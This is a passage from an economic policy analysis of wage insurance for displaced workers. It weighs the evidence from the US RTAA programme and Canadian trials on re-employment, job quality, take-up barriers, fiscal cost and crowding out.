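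Cahuc also found that wage insurance schemes are scarce, generally very small and sometimes combined with training or job search help, which makes it hard to learn much from them. The largest in the survey was in Japan, which paid workers aged 60 to 65 up to 15 percent of their current wage if their wages had dropped by at least a quarter. About 190,000 people were enrolled in 2012. Cahuc describes eligibility as depending on age and the fall in pay, so the scheme is of limited use for judging how displaced workers search.

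Hyman and colleagues cite Cahuc and agree that evidence was scarce, but they argue that the earlier programmes put obstacles in the way of the people they were meant to help, and that a programme without those obstacles did much better. They add that Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, which gave people leaving welfare a full year to find work, had effects close to RTAA's. Cahuc's survey predates the American results by six years.

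The reply is convincing for Germany, where the early studies could not have detected an effect even if the programme had worked, and the later trial was too imprecise to settle the question. It is less convincing for Canada, where a large randomised trial made a generous offer to people who knew about it and found a small gain in employment and lower earnings 15 months later. A cautious government planning wage insurance for workers displaced by automation would do better to budget for an employment gain nearer the Canadian 4.4 percentage points than the American 16.5, at least until a randomised trial tests an offer without the 26-week deadline.

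## Do recipients end up in worse jobs?

Returning to work sooner is less of a benefit if the new job is worse. The lower earnings in the Canadian trial could mean that recipients took worse jobs. Most of the earnings gain in the American study came from extra time in work, so that gain is weak evidence about job quality.

### How the payment could trap people, or help them learn

Wage insurance makes poor offers more attractive, but for at most two years. A worker who moves from a $40,000 job to a $32,000 one has an income of $36,000 while she collects benefits. When the payments stop, her income drops by 11 percent. By then she has spent two years in a lower-level job, some of her old skills may have faded, and employers may judge her by her current job. She might have done better to keep looking for another three months.

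The formula also gives a recipient less reason to seek higher pay while she collects payments. Under RTAA, a raise of $1,000 a year cut the payment by $500. At a subsidy rate of 75 percent, she would have kept only $250 of the raise. The only exception was workers sure to reach the $10,000 benefit cap, because they would still collect the full amount, over a longer period.

Supporters hoped wage insurance would help recipients move into better jobs. Hyman and colleagues trace this hope from a federal trade commission's report in 2000 to the Obama White House's proposal in 2016. For example, a machinist who wants to install heating systems may have to start on a trainee's wage. Wage insurance would cover half of the drop in pay while he learned a trade that could pay more later.

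Recipients' starting pay when they return to work would be lower whether they were trapped in bad jobs or retraining, so starting pay alone can't distinguish the two. If they were trapped, their pay would stay low and they would cluster at worse employers, whereas if they were retraining, more of them would change industry and their pay would rise faster.

### What the American workers' new jobs looked like

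Hyman and colleagues looked for these signs among about 56,000 people in their sample who had found new jobs, using the same comparison at age 50. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the study's published standard errors.

| Outcome | Ineligible workers just under 50 | Effect of eligibility | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in first full quarter back | $7,929 | +$338 | −$894 to +$1,571 |
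| The same, as a share of old pay | 61.6% | +5.3 points | −2.5 to +13.1 points |
| Pay in last full quarter of work | $9,910 | +$333 | −$917 to +$1,582 |
| Typical pay at similar employers, per quarter | $11,200 | −0.1% | −3.0% to +2.8% |
| Pay growth | 2.9% | −0.2 points | −3.7 to +3.3 points |
| Employer's size | about 800 workers | +40% | −23% to +156% |
| Number of employers | 1.92 | −0.04 | −0.22 to +0.14 |
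| Changed industry within three years | 62.7% | −0.9 points | −9.1 to +7.3 points |
| Changed industry within four years | 69.1% | −3.7 points | −11.7 to +4.3 points |
| Works in a different county after three years | 51.3% | +1.8 points | −6.0 to +9.6 points |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The results were similar when Hyman and colleagues left out the denied workers, except that eligible workers then joined significantly larger firms, the opposite of what we would expect if wage insurance trapped people in worse jobs. The conclusions also held when they included all certified petitions, not just those with high predicted take-up.

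They also found no sign of new salaries bunching just below the earnings limit, which would have happened if many workers had turned down slightly better-paid jobs to keep the payment.

After the payments ended, eligible workers also earned no less in their last full quarter of work than ineligible workers did. Their employment gain faded to roughly zero but did not become a loss. If people had taken jobs that were worth having only with the subsidy, some should have left when it stopped.

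### How large a fall the study could have missed

The estimate for starting pay is too imprecise to rule out moderate harm. Its standard error is $629, almost twice the size of the estimate, and its range extends down to a fall of 11 percent. A fall of 4.6 percent, like the one in Canada, is well within that range.

Measuring starting pay as a share of each worker's old pay accounts for large differences in earnings before the layoff and gives a more precise estimate. The low end of the estimate's range is a fall of 2.5 percentage points from 61.6 percent, or about 4 percent of starting pay.

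The most precise result comes from Hyman and colleagues, who compared the predicted average pay of the firms that eligible and ineligible workers joined. They can rule out a fall of more than about 3 percent for eligible workers. They predicted each firm's average pay from its age, size and detailed industry, but these explain only 45 percent of the variation in average pay between firms. The measure also leaves out a worker's position within the firm, so it would not detect eligible workers accepting more junior posts at the same kind of firm. Ineligible workers started on about $7,900 a quarter at firms whose predicted average was $11,200. This omission matters because, in Washington State, lower-paying employers accounted for only 17 percent of displaced workers' losses.

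These estimates are also averages over everyone who was eligible. If 30 percent of them collected wage insurance, as in Virginia, and only those recipients accepted worse jobs, a 10 percent cut in their pay would lower the group's average by 3 percent. The starting-pay estimate could not detect a drop that small.

The payroll records also don't include hours worked. RTAA generally paid only people in full-time jobs, so eligible workers may have chosen full-time over part-time work more often, which would raise their quarterly earnings even if their hourly pay had fallen.

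The evidence against the hope that wage insurance encourages retraining also has limits. Nearly two-thirds of ineligible workers changed industry within three years, so wage insurance had less room to raise that share. The estimates rule out increases of more than about 7 percentage points at three years and 4 at four, but not smaller ones. Hyman and colleagues suggest that younger people might respond more, because they have more years to earn back the cost of learning a new trade.

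For workers displaced by automation, a change of occupation would be a better measure than a change of industry. If software replaces a hospital bookkeeper and she becomes a receptionist in the same hospital system, the study by Hyman and colleagues would count her as having stayed in her industry. Braxton and Taska's account of technological job loss centres on moves like this to lower-paid occupations, but Hyman and colleagues do not estimate whether wage insurance makes them more common.

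### What happened when Canada's welfare subsidy ended

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project provides longer-term evidence on low-paid jobs taken because of a subsidy. *Estimating the Effects of a Time-Limited Earnings Subsidy for Welfare-Leavers* (Card and Hyslop, 2005) studies single parents in British Columbia and New Brunswick who had been on welfare for at least a year. Between 1992 and 1995, the trial randomly assigned 2,858 of them to a subsidy offer and 2,826 to a control group. Those offered the subsidy had one year to find a job of at least 30 hours a week, and could then collect it for up to three years, in any month they worked full time.

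A single mother with one child in New Brunswick could get $712 a month on welfare or earn $867 in a full-time minimum-wage job, a gain of about $1 for each hour worked. The subsidy added $817 a month to her earnings, which raised the gain to about $6.50 an hour.

About a third of the people offered the subsidy qualified. After about a year, employment among everyone offered it was 14 percentage points higher than in the control group. The gap narrowed to 6 points by the end of the third year and closed by month 52, when all payments had stopped. Between 60 and 80 percent of the extra jobs paid within $1 an hour of the minimum wage.

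By month 52, average hourly pay among people with jobs was about 2 percent lower in the group offered the subsidy than in the other group, a difference within the margin of error. The spread of wages was also similar. The subsidy had not left people in worse or better jobs than they would otherwise have held.

One reason is that the subsidy added little work experience. By month 52, people offered it had worked an average of 0.28 years more than the control group, having started the trial with about seven years of experience. Card and Hyslop cite research suggesting that this much extra experience would raise pay by only 1 or 2 percent. Eligible workers in the American study gained about the same amount of extra work, 1.26 quarters, and most had far longer careers behind them, so returning to work earlier was unlikely to teach them much on the job.

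The trial also shows how a deadline can push people into jobs they do not want to keep. Getting a job within the year secured up to $29,412 in payments for the New Brunswick mother, so it made sense to take almost any full-time job before the deadline and look for a better one later. Card and Hyslop attribute more than half of the subsidy's peak effect on welfare receipt to the incentive to qualify in time. Some people seem to have returned to welfare soon after qualifying. Others returned when their three years ended, and the share of qualifiers on welfare then rose by about 4 points. RTAA had no such deadline, but ATAA and the Canadian wage insurance trial did, which may partly explain why the Canadian trial's supplement group had lower earnings.

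Riddell and Riddell (2016), in *When Can Experimental Evidence Mislead?*, dispute the conclusion that the effects disappeared. Both provinces changed their welfare rules during the trial, and British Columbia made it harder to stay on welfare. The subsidy had already drawn many of the most employable people in its group into work, so the new rules could move more people into work in the control group. That would close the gap between the groups even if the subsidy had a lasting effect. Riddell and Riddell estimate that under stable rules the subsidy would have had lasting effects on welfare use and work. A 2020 journal version, *Interpreting Experimental Evidence in the Presence of Postrandomization Events*, repeats the argument. Their criticism concerns whether people worked, and it gives little reason to doubt that pay was similar in the two groups.

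The worry about skills has more support. Riddell and Riddell (2014), in *The pitfalls of work requirements in welfare-to-work policies*, found that the subsidy discouraged people from continuing their education. Many people in this population were studying: about 19 percent of those who had not finished high school at the start had a diploma by the end of the trial. A displaced worker of 50 is less likely to be considering a diploma, but a 30-year-old displaced by AI could have to give up a course to work full-time in a subsidised job.

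### Coaching as well as money

A smaller trial within the project tested whether people did better with job coaching as well as the subsidy. In *A Helping Hand Goes a Long Way*, Bobonis, Bonikowska and colleagues (2022) compared 293 single parents in New Brunswick who had the subsidy and up to three years of one-to-one coaching with 296 who had the subsidy alone. The researchers used tax records to follow both groups for 20 years.

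In the first 18 months, people with a coach were 6 to 12 percentage points more likely to leave a job by choice or move straight to another one, and their hourly pay was about 8 to 9 percent higher. They later worked at higher-paying firms. Over two decades, their annual earnings were 20 to 27 percent higher, or roughly $1,600 to $2,800 a year in 2010 Canadian dollars.

Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The people in the trial also differed a good deal from displaced workers, who have held steady jobs and may need less help with the basics of holding one. But the trial assigned people to groups at random, and its results suggest that a poor first job does less harm when someone helps the worker find the next one. RTAA offered no comparable coaching to people already in their new jobs, and Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance alone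 helped people move up.

### Partial unemployment benefits

Partial unemployment benefits also subsidise low-paid jobs, usually part-time or temporary ones. These jobs might lead to regular work by keeping skills in use and filling a gap on a CV, or they might take time away from looking for full-time work. Hyman and colleagues, citing a 2023 review by Tito Boeri and Pierre Cahuc, report larger effects for wage insurance than for partial benefits. The comparison is loose because the two payments support different kinds of job, and it offers little guidance on the quality of the jobs people end up in.

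### The case for helping people hold out

Critics who want to strengthen workers' bargaining position argue that wage insurance pays people to settle for less, and that the government should instead give them enough money to refuse bad offers. Farooq, Kugler and Muratori (2020) explain in *Do Unemployment Insurance Benefits Improve Match Quality* that households that cannot borrow may have to take the first job they find, even if it wastes their education and experience. Unemployment insurance, they say, gives these households time to find a job that suits them.

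A small raise can make up for a longer job search if wage offers hold steady, but falling offers make this harder. Suppose a 50-year-old refuses a job at $40,000 and searches for another three months on benefits of $5,000 a quarter, roughly the average in Hyman and colleagues' model. She gives up a net $5,000, which she can recover by age 65 with a job that pays about $340 a year more, a raise of less than 1 percent. But if offers fall by 0.8 percent a month, as Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender estimated for Germany, the typical $40,000 offer will have dropped to about $39,000 by then. To break even, she would have to find a job that pays about $1,300 more than that.

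Longer unemployment benefits let people be choosier about jobs but also keep them out of work for longer, and studies of benefit extensions test which effect is stronger. Most have found no gain in pay. The main exception, *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (Nekoei and Weber, 2017), used an age cutoff in Austria's benefit rules and found that people with longer benefits returned to better-paid jobs. The extension was nine weeks, according to the paper's 2014 version. Nekoei and Weber attribute the mixed findings across studies to the balance between the two effects, with smaller gains in pay where an extension lengthens unemployment more.

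In a comment on *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, Zhan disputes the Austrian result. Nekoei and Weber included people whose ages were far from the cutoff, which adds precision but relies more on the assumption that pay changes smoothly with age. When Zhan kept only people close to the cutoff, the gain was no longer statistically significant. There may have been no gain, or the sample may have been too small to detect one.

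American evidence is a little more favourable. *The long-run implications of extending unemployment benefits in the United States*, a summary by the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, reports that 53 more weeks of benefits during and after the Great Recession improved the match between workers and jobs by 0.9 percent for White workers. The gain was larger for workers of colour, who tend to have less in savings. This supports the idea that money helps people hold out for a better match, although 0.9 percent is a small gain from an extra year of benefits.

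Workers also need benefits to live on while they hold out for a better job. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment rose in 2026 but benefit claims did not. People without benefits may have to take the first offer whether or not wage insurance exists, and the payment would make up some of their lost wages.

RTAA made workers choose between wage insurance and TAA's extended unemployment benefits, although a government could offer both. Once a worker received her first wage insurance payment, she lost her right to the extended benefits, so she could not go back to a long search on the same terms if the new job turned out badly. A programme that let people return to their unused benefits within the first few months would make it less risky to try a lower-paid job, but it would also make it easier to quit one.

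## Why few eligible workers collect it

Wage insurance can speed up a job search only if workers know about it, and they must claim it to replace any lost pay. RTAA paid a little over 30,000 people between 2009 and 2021, or about 2,300 a year. TAA as a whole served 341,311 displaced workers between 2009 and 2022, according to Hyman and colleagues, so roughly one TAA user in eleven collected wage insurance. Many of the others were under 50, too young to qualify. The median age of TAA participants was 50 or over in every year from 2013. If half of all users were old enough, about 18 percent of that half collected.

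The take-up rate should also include eligible people who used no TAA service, who were about half of the total. Hyman and colleagues calculate from programme records that at most 25 percent of 50-year-olds who used a TAA service received wage insurance. Together, these figures imply that at most about one eligible worker in eight collected it. This is approximate because the estimate of half comes from people who lost their jobs before RTAA began.

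### Workers who were never due a payment

Many eligible workers could not have collected wage insurance because they found no job or found one that paid too much to qualify. The table applies two shares from the national study to 100 eligible workers. About 20 percent of workers just under 50 found no job within four years, and 32 percent of workers under 50 who found one earned too much to qualify.

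| What happened after the layoff | Workers |
|---|---|
| Found no job within four years | 20 |
| Found a job that paid more than the old one or more than the earnings limit | 26 |
| Took a pay cut and earned less than the limit | 54 |

If at most 12 or 13 of the 100 collected, fewer than a quarter of the 54 who might have been due a payment received one. Some of the 54 would still have been ineligible because they took part-time work, found a job after their two-year period ended, or returned to their old employer.

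For *National Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, Dolfin and Berk (2010) surveyed 2,860 workers in 26 states who qualified for TAA and had mostly lost their jobs between late 2004 and early 2008. Among those who used no TAA services, 18 percent had returned to their old employer, compared with 8 percent of those who used at least one. Workers who expect to be recalled have less reason to apply for help, as the U.S. Department of Labor (2013) noted in an evaluation of eligible people who did not participate in TAA.

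Even if a third of the 54 failed one of these conditions, only about a third of the rest would have collected. In the Canadian trial, where everyone in the supplement group knew about the offer, about 70 percent of those who qualified collected. The American programme therefore probably missed many people it should have paid.

### From layoff to payment

Before anyone could claim, the workers, their union or the firm had to file a petition with the Department of Labor for the whole plant. If nobody filed one, nobody at the plant could collect, and counts of eligible workers leave these people out. The Department has certified about 61 percent of petitions over TAA's history. A certified petition covered people who had lost jobs at the plant up to a year before the filing date or up to two years after it. A wage insurance programme for all displaced workers would not need this step, but one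 limited to AI layoffs would need some way to test whether AI caused the layoff.

The 2002 law cut the Department's deadline for certification decisions from 60 days to 40, according to *Initial Implementation of the Trade Act of 2002* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2009). Even so, Dolfin and Berk found that 54 percent of eligible workers lost their jobs before their firm was certified, and 14 percent waited more than six months for certification. During the first months of their job search, when wage insurance helped most, those who waited that long could not have known whether it would cover them.

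States then had to write to each covered worker and place a notice in local newspapers. Most also held information meetings, some before the layoff, but officials usually gave few details about TAA until the Department had certified the petition. Among people who used TAA, 80 percent remembered a letter from the state and 79 percent had attended a TAA meeting or met a TAA official, compared with 57 and 45 percent of eligible people who used no service. Two-thirds of those who remembered a letter said it came after they had left the job.

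TAA users who had lost their jobs because a plant closed or moved were more likely to get a letter and early help than those whose employer had cut a shift or run short of work. Automation may remove a few positions at a time in many offices. State officials would then have no single closure to respond to, and a notice system designed for closures would probably miss more people.

Workers then had to choose between training and wage insurance. Under the 2002 rules, those who wanted extended unemployment benefits had to enrol in training within eight weeks of certification or 16 weeks of the layoff, whichever was later, so they could face this choice before they had any job offers to compare with training. Many states softened the deadline by granting waivers. Training was also much better known than wage insurance. When Dolfin and Berk asked TAA users why they had applied, 65 percent mentioned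 training and 1 percent mentioned wage insurance.

A worker who found a qualifying job then had to apply and prove her new wage, usually with pay stubs. The State of Alaska's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a web page for claimants, lists proof of wages among the requirements. The page calls the benefit both RTAA and ATAA, which probably made it harder for claimants to tell which rules applied. The state agency checked the pay stubs against administrative earnings records, paid the worker directly every week, two weeks or month, and reviewed her wage monthly. Employers took no part and generally did not know who was collecting, so they could not remind new employees to apply.

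### What older workers knew about the pilot

Dolfin and Berk asked survey respondents aged 50 or over about ATAA, the pilot then in force. Among those who had used some TAA service, 57 percent knew about the pilot. Only 13 percent of those who knew had applied, and 54 percent of the applicants had received a payment.

| Step | Per 1,000 TAA users aged 50 and over |
|---|---|
| Knew about the pilot | 572 |
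| Applied | 76 |
| Received a payment | 41 |

Among eligible older workers who had used no TAA service, 39 percent knew about the pilot, and 14 percent of those who knew had applied. This group includes no one who received a payment, because Dolfin and Berk counted recipients as TAA users. Including TAA users, about 2 percent of eligible older workers collected payments.

Hyman and colleagues use this survey's figure of 53 percent awareness in their search model. The figure appears to pool everyone interviewed without adjusting for the survey's design. Dolfin and Berk interviewed more than three TAA users aged 50 and over for every non-user, although the two groups are about equal in size among eligible workers. Weighting the groups by their actual size lowers awareness to about 48 percent, which would reduce the model's predicted effect by about a tenth.

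The interviews took place an average of 28 months after the unemployment claim, so some people may have heard of the pilot only after they had found work or missed the deadline. The share who knew about it while they were looking for a job was probably lower than 48 percent. The survey also covers the pilot, and awareness may have grown after RTAA replaced it.

Lack of awareness of the pilot explains only part of the low take-up. If all 1,000 TAA users had known about it, and had applied and succeeded at the same rates as those who did know, 71 would have received a payment instead of 41. Most of the drop-off came between hearing about the pilot and applying. Dolfin and Berk asked TAA users who knew about it why they had not applied, and allowed more than one answer.

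| Reason for not applying | Share of TAA users who knew but did not apply |
|---|---|
| Could not find a job | 31% |
| Wanted training | 29% |
| Were not eligible | 16% |
| Missed the deadline | 11% |
| Did not understand the programme | 10% |
| Found a job | 10% |
| Retired | 9% |
| Too little money to be worthwhile | 7% |

Some of these people could never have collected, and those who chose training may have chosen well. About one in five said they had missed a deadline or did not understand the programme, problems that better administration might have prevented. Those two answers were about twice as common among non-users. The survey does not show why almost half of the applicants went unpaid. The last step in the table is uncertain because only about 85 of the TAA users interviewed had applied.

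Awareness also varied greatly between plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied five plant closures, four of which the Department had certified for the pilot. According to GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2006), 81 percent of the older workers who visited a public job centre after the Lear closure in Pennsylvania knew about wage insurance. None did after the Toro closure in Mississippi, where TAA covered only 40 people. Lear also had the highest take-up of the four, at about 18 percent of its older workers.

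Officials at three of the four plants told GAO that they discussed the pilot at information meetings. Some workers said the layoff and the volume of information had overwhelmed them, and they could not recall the details. GAO recommended that workers get more information after these first meetings, and the Department agreed. Comparing Lear and Toro suggests that local staff can make a large difference, but two plants are too few to show which methods work.

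### The 26-week deadline and the changes of 2009

The pilot's 26-week deadline kept out some older workers who wanted wage insurance. A former worker at the Weyerhaeuser paper mill in Washington State told GAO that he would have given up training for wage insurance if he could have found a job in time. He thought his high wages at the mill might have discouraged other employers from hiring him. If employers reacted this way to other workers too, the deadline was hardest on those who stood to lose the most pay.

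In June 2007 testimony titled *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, GAO suggested that Congress consider giving workers more time to qualify. Congress removed the deadline when it created RTAA in 2009 and changed several other rules at the same time.

| Rule | Pilot from 2002 | RTAA from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a job | 26 weeks | No fixed deadline, but a shorter payment period after a long search |
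| Training | Worker chose training or wage insurance | Worker could combine training with a part-time job and collect |
| Certification | Plant needed certification for the pilot as well as for TAA | Any certified plant qualified |

Take-up rose sharply between the pilot and RTAA. Under the pilot, about 4 percent of TAA users aged 50 and over collected. Under RTAA, the share was about 18 percent by the rough calculation above, and up to 25 percent among 50-year-olds. In Hyman and colleagues' Virginia records, it was 30 percent for people aged 50 to 54. These figures come from different sources and age groups, but differences in measurement alone can't explain a rise of at least fourfold.

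Ending the 26-week deadline can explain only part of the fourfold rise. About 40 percent of job finders took longer than 26 weeks, so admitting them would have raised the number of people who could collect by only about 70 percent. The simpler certification and freer choice over training presumably helped too, as did any improvement in outreach after GAO's report. The recession may also have contributed by leaving more people with pay cuts. Because nobody varied these factors separately, the 2009 reform is good evidence that looser rules raise take-up, but it gives little indication of which rule mattered most.

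### How low take-up distorts the evidence

Eligible workers who have never heard of wage insurance cannot respond to it, so they dilute the measured effect:

effect of eligibility = share who know about the offer × effect on those who know

Suppose the offer raises employment by 10 percentage points among people who know about it. The table shows the effect a study would measure at three levels of awareness. The last column gives the number of people a randomised trial would need in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant effect, assuming 40 percent would have a job without the offer.

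| Share who know about the offer | Measured effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | about 400 |
| 53% | 5.3 points | about 1,400 |
| 20% | 2 points | about 9,500 |

A study of 1,400 people in each group would probably detect the effect if half the eligible workers knew about the offer. If only a fifth knew, it would usually find no significant effect, and a reader might conclude that the payment did not work. Any evaluation of the pilot faced this difficulty, as the German studies did.

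The take-up figures also give a rough check on the size of the American estimates. Suppose the petitions that Hyman and colleagues selected for high expected take-up covered half of all eligible workers and included every recipient. Take-up among those workers would then be at most 25 percent. If recipients accounted for the entire 16.5-point employment gain at two years, two in three recipients would otherwise have been out of work. In Canada, the offer can have brought at most about one recipient in five into full-time work within six months.

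Two explanations could reconcile these numbers. Workers who never collected may also have searched harder because of the offer, as the search model implies. Or take-up in the study may have been higher than 25 percent, because Hyman and colleagues excluded people who changed jobs without a full quarter out of work. The 8.8-point estimate, which comes from certified workers alone, requires only that about one recipient in three would otherwise have been out of work. It fits the number of people paid better, which is another reason to prefer it for planning.

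### Remedies tried and untried

The best evidence comes from mailings. The German brochure raised awareness by about 20 percentage points and take-up by up to 3, so most of the men it informed still did not collect. In *Barriers to Benefits*, McQuillan and Moore (2026) tested letters about ordinary unemployment insurance in a larger US experiment with 50,000 people who were probably unemployed. The letters raised both applications and receipt, mostly among low-wage workers, but agencies also rejected a larger share of applicants who had received a letter. McQuillan and Moore conclude that the letters worked mainly by saving people the trouble of learning about the benefit, and less by correcting their beliefs about whether they qualified.

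The letters also modestly increased re-employment, although more generous unemployment benefits usually slow the return to work. This is encouraging for wage insurance, which gives people a direct reason to take a job. But letters may have less effect for wage insurance, because it pays only after people accept a lower wage and so may feel more remote than unemployment insurance, which pays them while they are out of work.

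Take-up rose after deadlines were lengthened in 2009, but other factors may have contributed. GAO's proposal that case workers provide follow-up information is sensible but has not been tested in a trial. In Dolfin and Berk's survey, people who attended a TAA meeting were more likely to know about wage insurance and to receive it, but people who were already interested may have been more likely to attend.

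Automatic payment would go further. State agencies already receive quarterly earnings reports from employers, and they used administrative earnings records to verify pay stubs under RTAA. They could calculate the payment from the employers' reports without waiting for a claim. If a worker's earnings fell from $12,500 to $10,000 a quarter, the agency would send her half the difference, $1,250. She would not have to know about the programme, apply by a deadline or submit pay stubs.

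The American, Canadian and German programmes all required workers to file claims, so there is no direct evidence on how automatic payment would work. Most states' records contain no hours, so an agency paying automatically could not tell a pay cut from a move to part-time work. Payments would also arrive at least a quarter late, and the agency would need other states' records to track workers who moved to another state.

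Automatic payment would raise take-up without necessarily shortening unemployment. A worker who first learns of the programme when the money arrives has already finished her search, so the payment makes up for lost pay but cannot have influenced which job she took or how soon. To influence the job search as well, an agency would have to tell people about the payment when they first claim unemployment benefits. It could use their old wage to show what they would receive at several lower wages. This would help office workers who lose their jobs one at a time, because each claim would trigger the notice even when no plant had closed.

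## What it costs, and whether it would still pay for itself as a large programme

Automatic payment would get wage insurance to more eligible workers, but it would also raise the cost. RTAA paid out only about $13 million a year on average. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the programme saved the government more than it cost, because eligible workers went back to work sooner, paid more tax and drew less in unemployment benefits. But that programme was too small to change the wages employers offered or the number of jobs left for other people, and a national programme might change both.

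### What recipients gain and what the government pays

Hyman and colleagues use a measure called the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

MVPF = value to recipients ÷ (programme costs − extra taxes and saved benefits)

Suppose the government gives someone $100. If she behaves as before, the MVPF is 1. If the money helps her find a better job and she pays $20 more in tax, the government's net cost is $80 and the MVPF is 1.25. If she works less and pays $25 less in tax, the net cost is $125 and the MVPF is 0.8. When the government's extra tax revenue and savings exceed the initial cost, the programme pays for itself, and economists by convention call the MVPF infinite.

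Hyman and colleagues worked out the costs and savings for each eligible worker, including people who never collected a payment.

| Item | Per eligible worker |
|---|---|
| Wage insurance payments | $2,970 |
| Administration | $149 |
| **Total cost** | **$3,119** |
| Saved unemployment benefits | about $6,340 |
| Extra tax on earnings | about $4,480 |
| **Total savings** | **$10,818** |

Hyman and colleagues report the total savings and say that slightly over half came from lower benefit payments. The benefit figure in the table is the average benefit of $5,031 a quarter multiplied by the 1.26 quarters of unemployment that eligible workers avoided. The remaining $4,480 is about a quarter of the $18,260 earnings gain, close to what income and payroll taxes would take. On these figures, the government gained about $7,700 for each eligible worker.

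The worker gained too, though by less than the rise in her earnings suggests. She received $2,970 in payments but about $6,340 less in unemployment benefits, a net loss of about $2,700 after tax. Her extra earnings were worth about $13,300 after tax, but Hyman and colleagues count only 60 percent of that, or about $8,000, because she gave up free time to earn it. Her overall gain was therefore about $5,000.

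### How wrong the estimate could be

The programme would break even if the true savings were $3,119, or 29 percent of the estimated $10,818. To reach that point, it would have to cut eligible workers' time out of work by just under five weeks, rather than 16, and raise their earnings by about $5,300 over four years. That leaves a wide margin for error. Hyman and colleagues found that the programme still paid for itself when they analysed only the certified workers, and remained highly cost-effective at the lower ends of their confidence intervals.

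Canada's result is close to the break-even point. Its trial raised full-time employment by 4.4 percentage points, which is 27 percent of the 16.5-point gain in the American study. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but the Canadian government lost money on the trial.

The payment figure of $2,970 is high for the programme as it actually ran. Hyman and colleagues multiplied the average payment of about $5,600 by 53 percent, the share of surveyed workers who knew about the pilot, as though everyone who knew had collected. At most about one eligible worker in eight did, which would put payments at about $700 per eligible worker. The $149 for administration is already based on take-up of one in eight. If both figures used that rate, the programme would break even at 8 percent of the estimated effect. If both used 53 percent, administration would cost about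 $630 per eligible worker and the break-even point would rise to 33 percent.

The higher figure is the better guide for planning a new programme. About 54% of eligible workers took a pay cut that could have qualified them, so RTAA would have cost roughly $2,970 if nearly all of them had collected.

The savings on unemployment benefits are less certain than the payments. The calculation counts a full quarter of benefits as saved for every quarter of unemployment avoided. This is reasonable for workers who could draw benefits for two years or more, as many could under TAA and the emergency extensions after 2008. But if benefits stop after 26 weeks, getting someone back to work in month 14 instead of month 18 saves no unemployment benefits.

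Even without any savings on benefits, the extra $4,480 in tax would cover the cost. If, in addition, earnings rose by only about $10,000, as they did among certified workers alone, the extra tax would be about $2,450 and the government would lose about $670 per eligible worker. The net result for someone displaced by automation is probably between these cases and the published one, because many eligible workers returned to work after a single quarter, when ordinary benefits would still have been available.

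Hyman and colleagues also left out some savings, such as lower spending on disability benefits and any extra tax after the fourth year. They left out savings on TAA training too, but insuring workers who never had access to TAA would not produce those savings.

### Comparison with unemployment insurance and training

Hyman and colleagues report that studies of unemployment insurance generally estimate MVPFs between 0.4 and 1. More generous benefits tend to keep people out of work for longer, so each dollar paid out costs the government more than a dollar. Studies of adult training often find modest benefits relative to costs, but Hyman's earlier research put the MVPF of TAA's training at 2.7. The closest match to the wage insurance result is a Norwegian reform that let people on disability benefits keep part of them while working. It brought in more tax than it paid out.

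The infinite MVPF shows that a small programme for workers around 50, most of whom went back to work anyway, paid for itself. It does not prove that the next dollar is better spent on wage insurance than on training, or that wage insurance could replace the other programmes. Unemployment insurance supports people who have no wages at all, and the MVPF for wage insurance depends partly on people leaving unemployment insurance early.

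The figure for TAA training is also a poor guide to American retraining in general. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million records from the main federal job programme, set up under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Among those with adequate records, 45 percent returned to the industry they had left and 27 percent to the same occupation.

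Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1, giving half the weight to the change in pay and half to whether the new job involved less routine work. Routine work is the kind that earlier waves of computers took over. The average score was 0.05, so participants on average ended up about where they had started. The small improvement came mainly from higher pay. Apprenticeships had the best results, but they made up only about 2 percent of the programme's training in 2023–24.

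The study has no comparison group, and it counts only people who had earnings afterwards, which Jacobs and Canedy say makes the results look better than they were. The score is also a poor measure of AI exposure, since someone who moved from filing to report writing would count as a success but might be more exposed than before. Still, neither the programme nor wage insurance has a record of moving many people out of threatened work. Workers eligible for wage insurance were no more likely than others to change industry.

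Some training does much better. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for industries with strong local demand have produced large and lasting gains in earnings, according to research cited in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). A government with a limited budget could reasonably offer these courses to people likely to finish them and wage insurance to the rest.

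### The bill for a national programme

Between 2023 and 2025, about 1.1 million Americans a year lost a job they had held for at least three years. Offering them RTAA's terms, at $3,119 each, would cost about $3.4 billion a year, or about 260 times what RTAA paid out. Extending the terms to everyone displaced, about 2.5 million people a year, would cost about $7.7 billion.

The government would have a net gain of about $8.5 billion a year if the published savings held for the 1.1 million workers, but the programme would cost $3.4 billion if it had no effect on how people searched for work. Many of these workers are younger than 50 and tend to find work faster, so the payment has less unemployment to shorten.

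The published savings are least certain for a large programme. Hyman and colleagues left other job seekers and employers out of their calculation partly because RTAA covered fewer than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants. They say that wages and time out of work would probably change under a broader programme, and they leave its effects on the whole labour market to future research.

### When one person's job is another person's loss

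Crowding out happens when subsidised job seekers take jobs that other job seekers would have filled. Suppose a town has 100 job openings and 150 people looking for work, 50 of whom have wage insurance. If everyone has the same chance, about 33 of the insured and 67 of the others find work. If each insured person sends out a quarter more applications, about 38 of the insured and 62 of the others find work.

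The town still has 100 people in new jobs. But a researcher comparing the two groups would find 77 percent of the insured in work against 62 percent of the uninsured, and would report a gain of 15 percentage points. This comparison would count the losses of the uninsured as part of the benefit.

RTAA's small size only partly protects the American study from this error. Its workers were heavily concentrated in particular places, and the study compared people just over and just under 50 laid off by the same firms. After a plant closure in a small town, the two groups might have applied for the same jobs, so some of the estimated gain could have come at the expense of the younger group.

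The number of jobs is not fixed. When people search harder, employers fill vacancies faster, which makes it cheaper to create new jobs. Economists use models of the whole labour market to estimate the size of this effect.

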